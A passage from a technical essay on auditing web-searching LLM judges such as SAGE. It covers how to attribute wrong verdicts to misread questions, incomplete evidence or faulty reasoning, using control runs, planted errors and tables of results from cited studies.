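Pavlíček and colleagues tested the same judge, Qwen 3.5, on the same claims with two kinds of evidence store. The small stores held only evidence that annotators had selected, such as 46 passages for the whole FEVER dataset, so the search was unlikely to miss it. The large stores held the full collections, with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The counts below cover wrong verdicts on claims that have reference evidence, with one search per claim.

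| What happened to the reference evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not in the search results | 0 | 28 |
| In the search results but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Complete in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, the judge had all the reference evidence for 56 of the 62 errors, so more searching could not have supplied anything the annotators thought necessary. Not all 56 were the judge's own mistakes, because automatic rules later overturned some of its verdicts.

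With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points:

| Dataset | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

In 68 of the 90 errors, the reference evidence didn't reach the packet. The search may have caused most of these errors, but the judge might still have been wrong if it had received the evidence.

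AVeriTeC is the clearest example. All 37 errors in which the evidence was missing from the store come from this dataset, and the meaning of "complete" changes between the two columns. A complete packet contained all the annotators' answers in the small stores, but in the full collections it only had to contain some passage, relevant or not, from every web page they cited. Other pages may contain the same facts. The collection lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the claims, and the judge was still right about 23 of them. Even for the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the collection, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13.

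On the two Wikipedia datasets, there were 27 errors on claims with reference evidence with either kind of store. Nearly all of the lost accuracy there came from claims labelled "not enough information", which the table of errors leaves out because they have no reference evidence. On FEVER, a plain keyword search returned complete evidence for 11 fewer claims than the main search method, but it led to more correct verdicts (66 compared with 62).

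A judge that searches the open web has no fixed document store, and most question datasets don't list the evidence behind each answer. But the raters in the labelling procedure above record the passage they relied on. An auditor can look for that passage, or another that establishes the same fact, first in the search results and then in the packet. For SAGE, this requires saving the original snippets as well as the summaries.

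### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor can test whether a gap caused an error by filling the gap and running the judge again. In an invented example, the judge gives 60 wrong verdicts.

The auditor first rewrites each question so it can only be read as intended, and the judge searches again. This corrects 14 verdicts. For the other 46, the auditor keeps the clarified question and gives the judge a complete evidence packet, which corrects 17 more. The remaining 29 stay wrong.

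Some of the 60 wrong verdicts would have changed if the auditor had simply rerun the judge, so we can't be sure that 14 errors came from misread questions, 17 from incomplete evidence and 29 from faulty reasoning. The auditor chose these verdicts because they were wrong on one run, so any that vary between runs can only improve on a new one. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their test on the full collections, about 8% of the wrong verdicts became correct without any intervention.

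The auditor therefore needs a control run that repeats the original question and search procedure. Suppose it corrects 5 of the 60 wrong verdicts. About 5 of the 14 corrections in the first stage would then probably have happened anyway, leaving 9 attributable to the clarified question. At the same rate, about 4 of the remaining 46 verdicts would have been corrected by chance in the second stage, leaving 13 corrections attributable to the evidence. The other 9 corrections (5 + 4) have no established cause. Several control runs would give a better estimate than one.

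Liang and colleagues included such a control when they tested whether a diagnosis could help a search agent recover. SearchAuditor, their error-tracing method, located the error in each failed run and wrote instructions for avoiding it. The agent then resumed from that point.

| What the agent received | Kimi K2.6: failed runs corrected | Quest-35B: failed runs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SearchAuditor's instructions | 17.4% | 10.3% |
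| A fresh start with no help | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| A general hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Instructions from a simpler method | 4.2% | 3.7% |

Without the control, in which the agents started over, SearchAuditor's instructions would seem about twice as useful as they were. The simpler method's instructions would also seem to help a little, although the agents did better by starting over. The comparison is imperfect because a fresh start discards earlier mistakes, while the other runs continue from them. An audit's control should differ from the test only in the change under study.

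Small differences in presentation can also affect accuracy. In one comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge received the same passages for 99 of 100 AVeriTeC claims, but in a different order for 31 of them. Accuracy was 65% with one order and 61% with the other, though ordinary variation between runs may explain part of that gap. A substitute packet should therefore resemble the original in length, format and order, and it should not state the verdict. Some of the annotators' answers in the small AVeriTeC stores state it, which makes the judge's task easier than with ordinary web pages.

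The order of the substitutions also changes the result. In the invented example, suppose the auditor tries each change separately and then both together. Leaving chance aside, the 60 verdicts might divide like this:

| What corrects the verdict | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The clarified question, but not the evidence alone | 6 |
| The complete evidence, but not the question alone | 12 |
| Either change alone | 8 |
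| Only both changes together | 5 |
| Neither | 29 |

If the auditor clarifies the question first, that corrects 6 + 8 = 14 verdicts, and adding the missing evidence then corrects another 12 + 5 = 17. If the auditor adds the evidence first, that corrects 12 + 8 = 20, and clarifying the question then corrects another 6 + 5 = 11. The judge's errors are the same either way, but in the second order incomplete evidence seems almost twice as common as misreading.

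In the eight verdicts that either change can correct, the judge probably misread the question and so searched for the wrong thing. Clarifying the question leads the judge to the right passage, and supplying the passage makes the search unnecessary. The coding rule assigns these cases to contextual misunderstanding because the query failed first, so clarifying the question first is consistent with the rule.

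It's better still to run each case four times, with neither change, each change alone, and both. That takes 240 runs for 60 verdicts, which would cost about a dollar at SAGE's prices. Most of the expense is the time people spend writing the clarified questions and assembling the packets. The auditor should also try the same changes on some correct verdicts, since rewriting a question can introduce new errors.

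The 29 verdicts that stay wrong may have causes other than faulty reasoning. The label may be wrong, the new question may still be ambiguous, or the packet may lack something the auditor took for granted. To check, the auditor can give the same question and packet to someone who hasn't seen the case. If that person can't reach the correct verdict either, the judge's reasoning may not be at fault.

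### Planting errors to see which ones a judge catches

All these methods start with an error and look for its cause. An auditor can also insert a known error and check whether the judge detects it.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 pairs from recorded runs of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Each pair had an original run or report and a copy in which a language model had changed one place to add an error. The errors were in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of tools in 132, and the final report in 200. Two annotators checked that each copy contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86.

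The judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if it gave the original a higher score. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that gave every run the same score would get 0%. Of the 14 judges, the best in each group detected about half of the errors.

| Location of the error | Best judge | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
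| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A model that did well on one group of errors did not necessarily do well on another. Qwen3-32B detected none of the errors in reasoning but 39.5% of those in reports. GPT-OSS-120B, which was best on reasoning, detected only 27.3% of the errors in tool use.

Judges did much better when they scored individual steps instead of a whole run. GPT-5.4's detection of reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. One bad step may have little effect on the overall score of a long run. But scoring the whole run worked better for some errors, such as superficial reflection or a gradual drift off topic, because no single step looks wrong. An auditor who uses a model to screen records for errors should have it score both the individual steps and the whole run.

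In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on short answers with planted errors. For each of 2,092 questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation and a flawed version with one of four errors: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. The judges then chose the better answer without searching the web.

The researchers reported accuracy separately for eight conditions rather than as one combined score. Four correspond to the types of error. Three others test whether the judge stays right when the wording is more polished, the flawed answer is longer, or the two answers swap places. In these three tests, the judge must be right both before and after the change, since a judge that is consistently wrong is no use. The last tests whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict.

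Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, which made them hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 139 pairs without using the judges' earlier mistakes to select them. Four of the seven judges show how the results differ:

| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Missing qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
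| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall but usually preferred the answer that left out a needed qualification. GPT-4o-mini was the worst overall and usually preferred the answer with the invented fact, but it was second best on missing qualifications. Only 30 pairs had a missing qualification, so the scores on them are uncertain. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 23% to 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Still, a judge's overall score is a poor guide to which errors it will miss.

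Search might not help a judge much in spotting omissions. An invented fact can conflict with a source, but an answer that leaves out an exception may contain only true statements, which a search will tend to confirm.

The detection rates also depend on which model plants the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, judges scored up to 40 points lower, even though the errors were rated equally subtle. The judges ranked similarly on both models' errors in four of the five conditions the researchers could compare. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting how many errors a judge will miss in ordinary use.

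Neither study tested judges that run their own searches, but an auditor could adapt the method. The starting point is a run that ended in the right verdict, and the auditor damages one step:

- To plant a contextual misunderstanding, replace the first query with one that misreads the question.
- To plant incomplete evidence, delete the deciding fact from the summary.
- To test for reasoning errors, keep the question and the packet but replace the candidate answer with a wrong one that the packet contradicts.

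The judge then continues from the altered step. If it still reaches the right verdict, a later step has made up for the change, perhaps a refined query that found the deleted fact again. In the last test, the judge makes a reasoning error if it accepts the new answer.

The auditor chooses how many errors of each kind to plant, so the results can't show how common each cause is in practice. Measuring that requires a random sample of real errors, which people then code by cause. The auditor can test these coders by mixing planted cases into the sample without telling them, then checking how often they identify the right cause. Coders who mistake a deleted fact for a reasoning error in the planted cases will probably make the same mistake with missing evidence in the real ones, and so overstate the share of errors caused by faulty reasoning.

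## When the judge misreads the question

Many questions that look clear have more than one answer. To build the AmbigQA dataset, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Ambiguous Open-domain Questions*, had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two answers. Badshah and colleagues found SAGE's misreadings particularly evident on AmbigQA. But SAGE's scores on the dataset don't measure its performance on ambiguous questions alone, because SAGE was tested on questions from the development set, where 49% have only one listed answer.

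SAGE's prompt for the first query mentions ambiguity, but the required output allows only one query and one "aspect" of the question to focus on. A model that identifies two readings still has to pick one, and the evidence it gets depends on that choice.

### How a misreading starts

Sometimes two people share a name. Clay Matthews Jr. and his son Clay Matthews III both played American football, and AmbigQA gives career totals of 69.5 sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) for the father and 91.5 for the son. If someone asks how many sacks "Clay Matthews" had, a query with only that name may return snippets about only the son. The summary then contains only the son's total, and the judge wrongly rejects 69.5 because it contradicts the evidence, although every step after the query looks sound.

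A later search can correct this kind of mistake. In the *Roseanne* case, SAGE's first query named the actress Roseanne Barr, but its second was for cast members of the show.

A missing date or place causes similar trouble. "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" had one answer in 2015 and another in 2017, and a judge that searches today will find a third. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real test question that leaves out the year, the competition and the meaning of "richest". The stored answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is possible if "the championship" means England's second division; Manchester City plays in the first. A judge could accept either answer or neither, depending on what it searched for.

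A judge can easily lose a question's qualifiers when it searches, because search queries are often just keywords. In *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, Meredith and Derek marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. If the question is about the legal wedding and the judge searches for "Meredith Derek wedding season", it may find season 5 and reject the right answer, season 7. Losing words such as "first", "before" and "original" is also risky, because the best-known event is often not the earliest one.

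The candidate answer can also mislead the judge. This doesn't affect SAGE's first query, but later queries draw on reflections that discuss the answer. From the second round on, the judge may search for evidence about the question the candidate answered instead of the one the user asked.

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied answers that can lead to this mistake. The answers were about Indian mutual funds, which come in two versions with different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to people who bought it through a distributor. An answer that gives one figure without naming the version is correct for some investors but perhaps not for the person asking.

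GPT-6.1 Sol judged 162 answers from three older models. In 52 of them, the model had interpreted a vague question differently from what was intended and hadn't said so. The judge saw the data behind each answer and a description of every data field, but not the intended interpretation. It accepted 42 of the 52 answers.

Evidence can even make a judge more lenient. In another part of the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol knew the intended reading. It accepted 4 of 70 wrong answers to vague questions without the data and 28 with it, probably because the figures in the answers matched those in the data. When it was also given the field descriptions, it accepted none. A much smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, also became more lenient with the data, accepting 21 of the 70 instead of 9. Yadav and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern and noticed it only after the experiment, so it needs to be tested in a new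 one.

### The Royal Liverpool Hospital

Badshah and colleagues illustrate contextual misunderstanding with the question "When does the new Royal Liverpool Hospital open before redevelopment?" The candidate answer was 2022 and the correct answer was 1978. The published record includes two rounds of searching:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| First query | "Royal Liverpool Hospital original opening date before redevelopment" |
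| First summary | The hospital opened in 1978 |
| First reflection | The candidate answer gives 2022, but the original opening was in 1978 |
| Second query | "Royal Liverpool Hospital redevelopment opening date 2022" |
| Second summary | The hospital reopened in 2022 after structural repairs |
| Second reflection | The question is about the opening before redevelopment |
| Verdict | Right (a false acceptance) |

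The question is confusing because "the new Royal" now means the building that took its first patients on October 4, 2022 (Liverpool University Hospitals, 2022). Only the phrase "before redevelopment" points to the older hospital, which was also new in 1978. An AmbigQA annotator may have added that phrase, since the annotators wrote a slightly edited question for each answer they found. Without it, 2022 would be a good answer.

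The second summary also makes it easier to treat the two openings as one event, because it describes a single hospital that "reopened". The 2022 hospital was a new building, and the old one closed that October.

The verdict can reasonably be called a reasoning error. The judge's first query had the right meaning, its first search found the right date, and it stated what the question was about in both reflections. All of this was in its evidence packet, so it had what it needed to reject 2022. The case also fits poorly with the paper's description of contextual misunderstanding, in which the judge misinterprets the question and so writes inaccurate or incomplete queries.

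But the second query suggests that the judge had started to follow the candidate answer. The query contains "2022", which appears in neither the question nor the first summary and almost certainly came from the candidate answer, by way of the reflection. Searching for that date was a reasonable way to check the answer, but the search found evidence that 2022 was the right date for a different event. If the judge then checked the answer against that event, it misread the question at the verdict step.

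The reflections are not conclusive because someone seems to have added comments to them, as in the example about the two bands. The first one contains the words "the judge misinterpreted the question's intent", and whoever wrote them may also have added the correct reading of the question. Misreading still seems the better label, since 2022 is acceptable only if the judge ignores "before redevelopment".

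An auditor with the original record could check whether the wording caused the error by repeating only the final step. The auditor would keep the evidence and reflections the same but change the question to "In what year did the original Royal Liverpool Hospital, which has since closed, open?" If the judge now rejects 2022, the wording was the problem. If it still accepts 2022 despite the clearer question, it is reasoning badly. A few runs with the original wording would show how often the verdict changes by chance.

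### How much the search query matters

Badshah and colleagues also checked the three queries in each of the 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with the human majority. They left out a single third-round query because the annotators couldn't agree on it.

| Query | Sufficient | Partly sufficient | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 15 | 8 |
| Second | 69 | 25 | 6 |
| Third | 70 | 22 | 7 |

Only 13 of the 199 refined queries from SAGE were off-topic. But the share of queries that were only partly sufficient rose from 15% in the first round to 24% in the later two, perhaps because refined queries cover narrower points. The audit covered no cases in which SAGE agreed with people, so it can't show whether poor queries are more common when the verdict is wrong.

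A query can also be on topic but have the wrong meaning, like the "MLB" query in the perfect-game example. Rating queries by topic will miss many of these errors. And in the hospital case, a good first query didn't prevent the wrong verdict.

Badshah and colleagues measured the value of writing queries by comparing SAGE with a version that searched for the question exactly as worded. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, and the scores are Macro-F1 against the human majority.

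| Model that wrote the answers | AmbigQA: question as worded | AmbigQA: written queries | HotpotQA: question as worded | HotpotQA: written queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Written queries did better in all six comparisons, though the gain of 0.12 on GPT-4o-mini's AmbigQA answers is twice the next largest. The simpler version also had no refined queries to follow up on gaps in the evidence, so some of the gain is probably unrelated to how well the judge read the question.

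A judge that searches with the question's original wording cannot lose a qualifier before the search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a later judge that works this way. It searches only when its first verdict is uncertain, and then only once, using the question itself as the query. A judge could also search for the original question first and write its own queries afterward, but neither paper tests that combination.

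### Testing whether the judge understood

A direct test is to have the judge restate the question before it sees the candidate answer. The restatement should include the subject, the fact requested, the time and place, and any qualifiers. Two people compare it with a reading they wrote in advance and mark each part as kept, changed or missing. A restatement of the hospital question that omits "before redevelopment" fails, even if the verdict is right.

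The judge then restates the question again after seeing the candidate answer. If the second restatement is closer to the answer's reading of the question, the answer has influenced the judge. If both restatements are correct but the verdict isn't, the auditor can look for the error in the evidence or the reasoning.

The closest evidence for this idea comes from a model that answered questions rather than judging answers. Yadav and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b state what each question asked for and what each data field measured before answering. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, and it asked the user for clarification 33 times instead of once. A judge usually has no user to ask, so the same caution would probably lead it to abstain or reject right answers.

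Another test uses pairs of questions that differ in one detail. AmbigQA contains thousands of such pairs because of the way the annotators edited the questions. The judge checks both answers against both questions, which gives four verdicts per pair. For the two football players, the correct verdicts are:

| Question about | Answer: 69.5 sacks | Answer: 91.5 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clay Matthews Jr. | Right | Wrong |
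| Clay Matthews III | Wrong | Right |

A judge that ignores the difference between the two questions will give each answer the same verdict both times, so it will get exactly two of the four verdicts right, whichever answers it prefers. A judge should pass a pair only if it gets all four right, which random guessing would achieve once in 16 pairs on average. Grouping the results by the kind of detail that changed (a name, a date, a word such as "first") shows which kinds the judge overlooks.

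These pairs have been public since 2020, so the judge may have seen them in training, and some of the answers are out of date. An auditor should recheck the answers and add new pairs.

Once a judge has passed a pair, the auditor can give it the ambiguous version, "How many sacks did Clay Matthews have in his career?", with each answer in turn. The two verdicts reveal how it handles the ambiguity:

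| Verdict on 69.5 | Verdict on 91.5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | It accepts any valid reading |
| Right | Wrong | It assumes the father |
| Wrong | Right | It assumes the son |
| Wrong | Wrong | It wants both totals, or finds neither reading acceptable |

Testing the clear questions first is important. A judge that adopts whatever reading the answer suggests will also accept both totals here, but it will wrongly accept both even when the question names the player.

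### Which readings should count

If the question lacks a date or place, the easiest fix is to add it to the judge's instructions. An auditor often knows when and where the user asked the question.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, gave judges follow-up questions and answers that clarified what the user wanted, then had them choose the better of two responses. With this context, model judges agreed with one another 3 to 10 percentage points more often, and in some comparisons a different model won. Higher agreement doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate, however, and language models invented the context, so it may not match what the original users wanted.

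The study of mutual funds comes closer to measuring accuracy. When GPT-6.1 Sol had the field descriptions but not the intended reading, it accepted 42 of 96 wrong answers and rejected 17 of 61 acceptable ones. When it also had the intended reading, it accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 23 of the acceptable ones. The judge's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the added context may not explain the whole change.

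The context has to come from the user or the situation, not from the stored answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had models that could see the stored answers rewrite unclear questions, and GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3% (measured by word overlap with those answers). Showing them the answers was reasonable for estimating how much unclear wording lowers scores, but in an audit it would mean choosing the reading that fits the stored answer and marking a right answer to another reading as wrong.

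When the user's meaning is unknown, the judge can list the possible readings and search for each. Questions in AmbigQA have an average of 2.1 distinct answers, so running SAGE once per reading would take roughly twice the compute. Ambiguity often becomes apparent only after the judge has read some of the evidence, so the judge should update its list after the first search.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to warn search agents that a question may be ambiguous. The agents received 211 deliberately ambiguous questions, most of them in Chinese. The warning raised their average score for detecting ambiguity (F1) from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Agents that kept searching when they should have asked for clarification often did worse than if they had guessed.

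*InteractComp* (2025), another test of search agents, found that search performance improved sevenfold over 15 months, while the ability to resolve ambiguity by asking questions stagnated. There are signs of progress since then. When GPT-6.1 Sol answered the mutual fund questions itself, it pointed out the problem or asked for clarification in 88 of 126 answers, compared with 18 of 126 for the three older models. But as a judge, it accepted most of the answers in which a model had chosen another reading without saying so.

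The most lenient policy is to accept an answer that is right under any valid reading, as SAGE's human raters did when a question had several references. This is fair when a model has no way to determine what the user meant, but it can also give credit for wrong answers. A model with outdated knowledge could get credit for naming almost any recent *Family Guy* season, and 2022 would pass as the hospital's opening date if the judge treated "before redevelopment" as optional.

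*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognize questions they can't properly answer, is stricter. A model gets credit for acknowledging that a question is ambiguous, even if it then answers each reading, but not for giving a single answer without any caveat.

To stay somewhat lenient without excusing every error, a judge should list the possible readings of the question before it sees the candidate answer. Each reading must fit every word of the question, and the judge should add another later only if the evidence reveals one. If an answer is right under only one reading and doesn't specify that reading, the judge can record this instead of marking the answer right or wrong.

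The auditor can then report a strict score and a lenient one. Under Yadav and colleagues' strict standard, 96 of the 162 mutual fund answers were wrong. If the 52 based on another, unstated reading of the question counted as right, only 44 would be wrong, although the study's coders didn't always agree on which answers belonged in that group.

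## When the evidence is missing or was never read

A judge can understand a question and still rule without the fact needed to settle it. Badshah and colleagues attributed 15% of SAGE's disagreements with people to incomplete evidence, but they used one search engine and questions that a short snippet can often answer. The share could be much larger with another engine or on other subjects.

The fact can drop out at four points. An auditor can tell them apart by looking for the fact by hand.

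| Where the fact drops out | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The searchable collection doesn't contain it | A thorough search by a person also fails |
| The search misses it | A better query or another search engine finds it |
| The snippet or summary omits it | The page behind a search result contains it, but the evidence packet doesn't |
| The judge never opens the page | The results list the page, and the judge had a tool to open it but didn't |

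SAGE reads only snippets, so it loses whatever they leave out.

### Facts outside the collection

Even a source as large as Wikipedia leaves a lot out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample. Of 1,000 subjects chosen at random, only 567 had a Wikipedia article. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled.

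For the other 433 subjects, the researchers searched 133 trusted websites, such as government sites, journals and news agencies. They found usable pages on 311 of the subjects, but these pages did not settle 41.8% of the claims. Some of the missing facts were probably online, because each search used only the subject's name and the judge read at most three pages.

The gap widens for obscure subjects. The collection started with one article, on the engineer Vannevar Bush, and expanded through links. For subjects one link away from him, Wikipedia left 4% of the claims unsettled. For subjects six links away, it left 43% unsettled but still contradicted only 1%. A judge that counted every unsettled claim as wrong would report 44% of the claims about these distant subjects as false.

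### Facts the search misses

Badshah and colleagues ran SAGE with three search services and changed nothing else. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers. The table gives kappa with the human majority, including the earlier Serper results for comparison.

| Dataset | Procedure | Serper | Brave | Tavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | One search, no summary | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| AmbigQA | One SAGE round | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
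| AmbigQA | Three SAGE rounds | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | One search, no summary | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA | One SAGE round | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | Three SAGE rounds | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Three rounds of searching did better than one with every search service, not just Serper, but the level of agreement varied by service. If 63% of the AmbigQA answers were right, as the GPT-4 grader with references found, the three-round kappas correspond to about 13 disagreements in 300 answers with Serper, 21 with Brave and 42 with Tavily.

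The judge and its instructions were the same each time, so most of the extra disagreements when the judge used Tavily probably come from weaker search results. The researchers didn't sort Tavily's errors by cause, but incomplete evidence probably accounts for a much larger share of them than the 15% found with Serper.

On HotpotQA, further searching reduced Tavily's deficit to Serper from 0.22 after a single search to 0.03 after three rounds. It isn't clear why this didn't happen on AmbigQA, where the gap was 0.20 at the start and 0.21 at the end.

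One of SAGE's published runs shows how a second search can fill a gap. The question was which of two tennis players, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart, was born first. The candidate answer correctly named Stewart but gave his birth year as 1957. SAGE's first query was only about Frana, and Stewart's birth date was flagged as missing in the reflection step. The second query showed that Stewart was born in 1946, and SAGE accepted the answer.

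Searching again helps less if the question is so vague that the new query also goes off topic. Badshah and colleagues studied a judge that searches only when it is unsure. They report that the reasons search failed to correct a wrong verdict included off-topic results and relevant snippets that lacked the specific fact needed.

### Snippets and unopened pages

How much a judge can learn from snippets depends heavily on the subject. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected facts that had changed after the models' training, such as an athlete's club or a company's latest revenue. For each fact, they saved ten search results and checked whether any snippet contained the current answer and whether any contained the old one.

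| Kind of fact | Number of facts | Current answer in a snippet | Old answer in a snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of well-known people | 43 | 91% | 53% |
| Company finance | 50 | 90% | 44% |
| Athletes' clubs | 47 | 72% | 70% |
| Senior company officers | 13 | 69% | 62% |
| Chemical safety classifications | 8 | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 62 | 8% | 0% |

The snippets contained the current answer for 136 of the 223 facts (61%). SAGE reads three snippets per search instead of ten, so one of its searches would probably find fewer current answers. The rate was lowest for drug labels because the new clause is usually deep inside a long document. For athletes, the old club appears in the snippets about as often as the new one, so a judge that reads only the snippets has to work out which is current.

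Models often don't open the pages they find, even when they can. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, and told it the date was August 8, 2026. Luna searched PayPal's website once, with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had become CEO on March 1.

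Such errors are uncommon for Luna. With its own web search, it was right about 432 of the 443 claims it gave a verdict on. But across all the tasks in the study, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. When the researchers gave Luna and six other model configurations the same saved results, the share of cases in which a model relied on snippets alone ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b.

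Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, partly because qwen3-8b, the least accurate model, also opened the fewest pages. A separate experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Three models checked 50 outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for, with different evidence each time. The table shows how many they accepted (the totals vary because some replies were empty).

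| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with a tool to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt almost eliminated the error for two of the models. With search results, gemma-4-31b made 14 errors, all without opening a page.

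Qwen3-8b accepted far more outdated claims with search results than with no evidence. Without search, it often gave no verdict. Across the study's full set of claims, it gave 221 verdicts without search and 355 with it. The snippets may have raised its confidence enough to give a verdict, and many of them named the old club.

Asking the models to cite sources hardly changed how many outdated claims they accepted from search results. But an auditor could have caught most of the outdated answers that came with a citation by comparing each answer with the cited page. When the models answered open questions with sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers and in 6 of 694 for current ones.

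The eight claims that qwen3-8b accepted with the right page in its prompt are a different problem, because it had the evidence. Walters and colleagues examined three models in a similar situation, where a fact sheet named the old club and an attached page named the new one, and estimated how strongly each layer favoured each club. In qwen3-8b's failures, the upper layers favoured the new club at first, but the last few favoured the old one. The page had raised support for the new club without lowering support for the old one enough. This describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause.

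### Two ways to fill the gap

A judge without the deciding fact can wrongly accept an answer because it remembers something similar or finds the answer plausible, or wrongly reject one because the evidence doesn't mention it. SAGE's instructions encourage both errors.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the instructions let the judge rule "True" if its own knowledge supports the answer and it is confident. Otherwise, it should rule "False" or state that it has insufficient information. But the required output only allows "True" or "False". A judge that finds the evidence insufficient can say so in its explanation, but it must still choose a verdict, and "False" is the only one the instructions suggest.

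When the search fails, the verdict depends on what the judge model learned in training. The judge may reject a right answer about an obscure person and accept a wrong answer that matches a common belief.

In the paper's example of incomplete evidence, SAGE rejected a correct answer. The question described a Hong Kong actor, martial artist and director who starred with Michelle Yeoh in the film *Wing Chun*, and asked which tournament he had won several times. The candidate answer identified him as Donnie Yen and the tournament as wushu, a Chinese martial art. In its summary, SAGE confirmed that Yen was in the film but found no evidence that he had won wushu tournaments. In its reflection, it described the information as incomplete and requested more sources, but it then ruled the answer wrong.

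The reflection was sound, because nothing in the packet contradicted the answer. "Not enough evidence" would have been the right verdict, but SAGE couldn't give it. The published record contains one summary and no queries, so it doesn't show whether SAGE searched for Yen's martial arts career. The summary is mainly about the film, which suggests the search identified the actor and got no further.

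When a judge accepts an answer from memory, the problem is harder to notice because the verdict is often right. This is riskiest when the same model writes and judges the answers, since the false information that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it.

*Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025) tested a related design. Two GPT-4o-mini agents researched each question separately, and a GPT-4o-mini judge chose between their answers or wrote its own, using its memory if necessary. When only one agent was right, the judge chose correctly in 80 of 95 cases on FEVER and 48 of 53 on HotpotQA. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, it corrected 1 of 88 on FEVER and none of 115 on HotpotQA. The models may have shared a false belief, or the agents may have found the same misleading evidence.

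### What silence is worth

Whether silence should count against an answer depends on what the search would have found. Let *s* be the chance that the search finds support for a right answer, and *c* the chance that it finds something that contradicts a wrong one. If the evidence does neither, then

odds that the answer is right = odds before the search × (1 − s) / (1 − c)

When a question has a single answer, a passage that would confirm a right answer would usually also contradict a wrong one. For example, a page that names Yen's tournament would either confirm "wushu" or contradict it. *s* and *c* are then about equal, so evidence that neither confirms nor contradicts an answer doesn't change the odds that it is right. If 63% of the answers were right before the search, about 63% of those with such evidence are right too, and a judge that rejects them all will be wrong more often than right.

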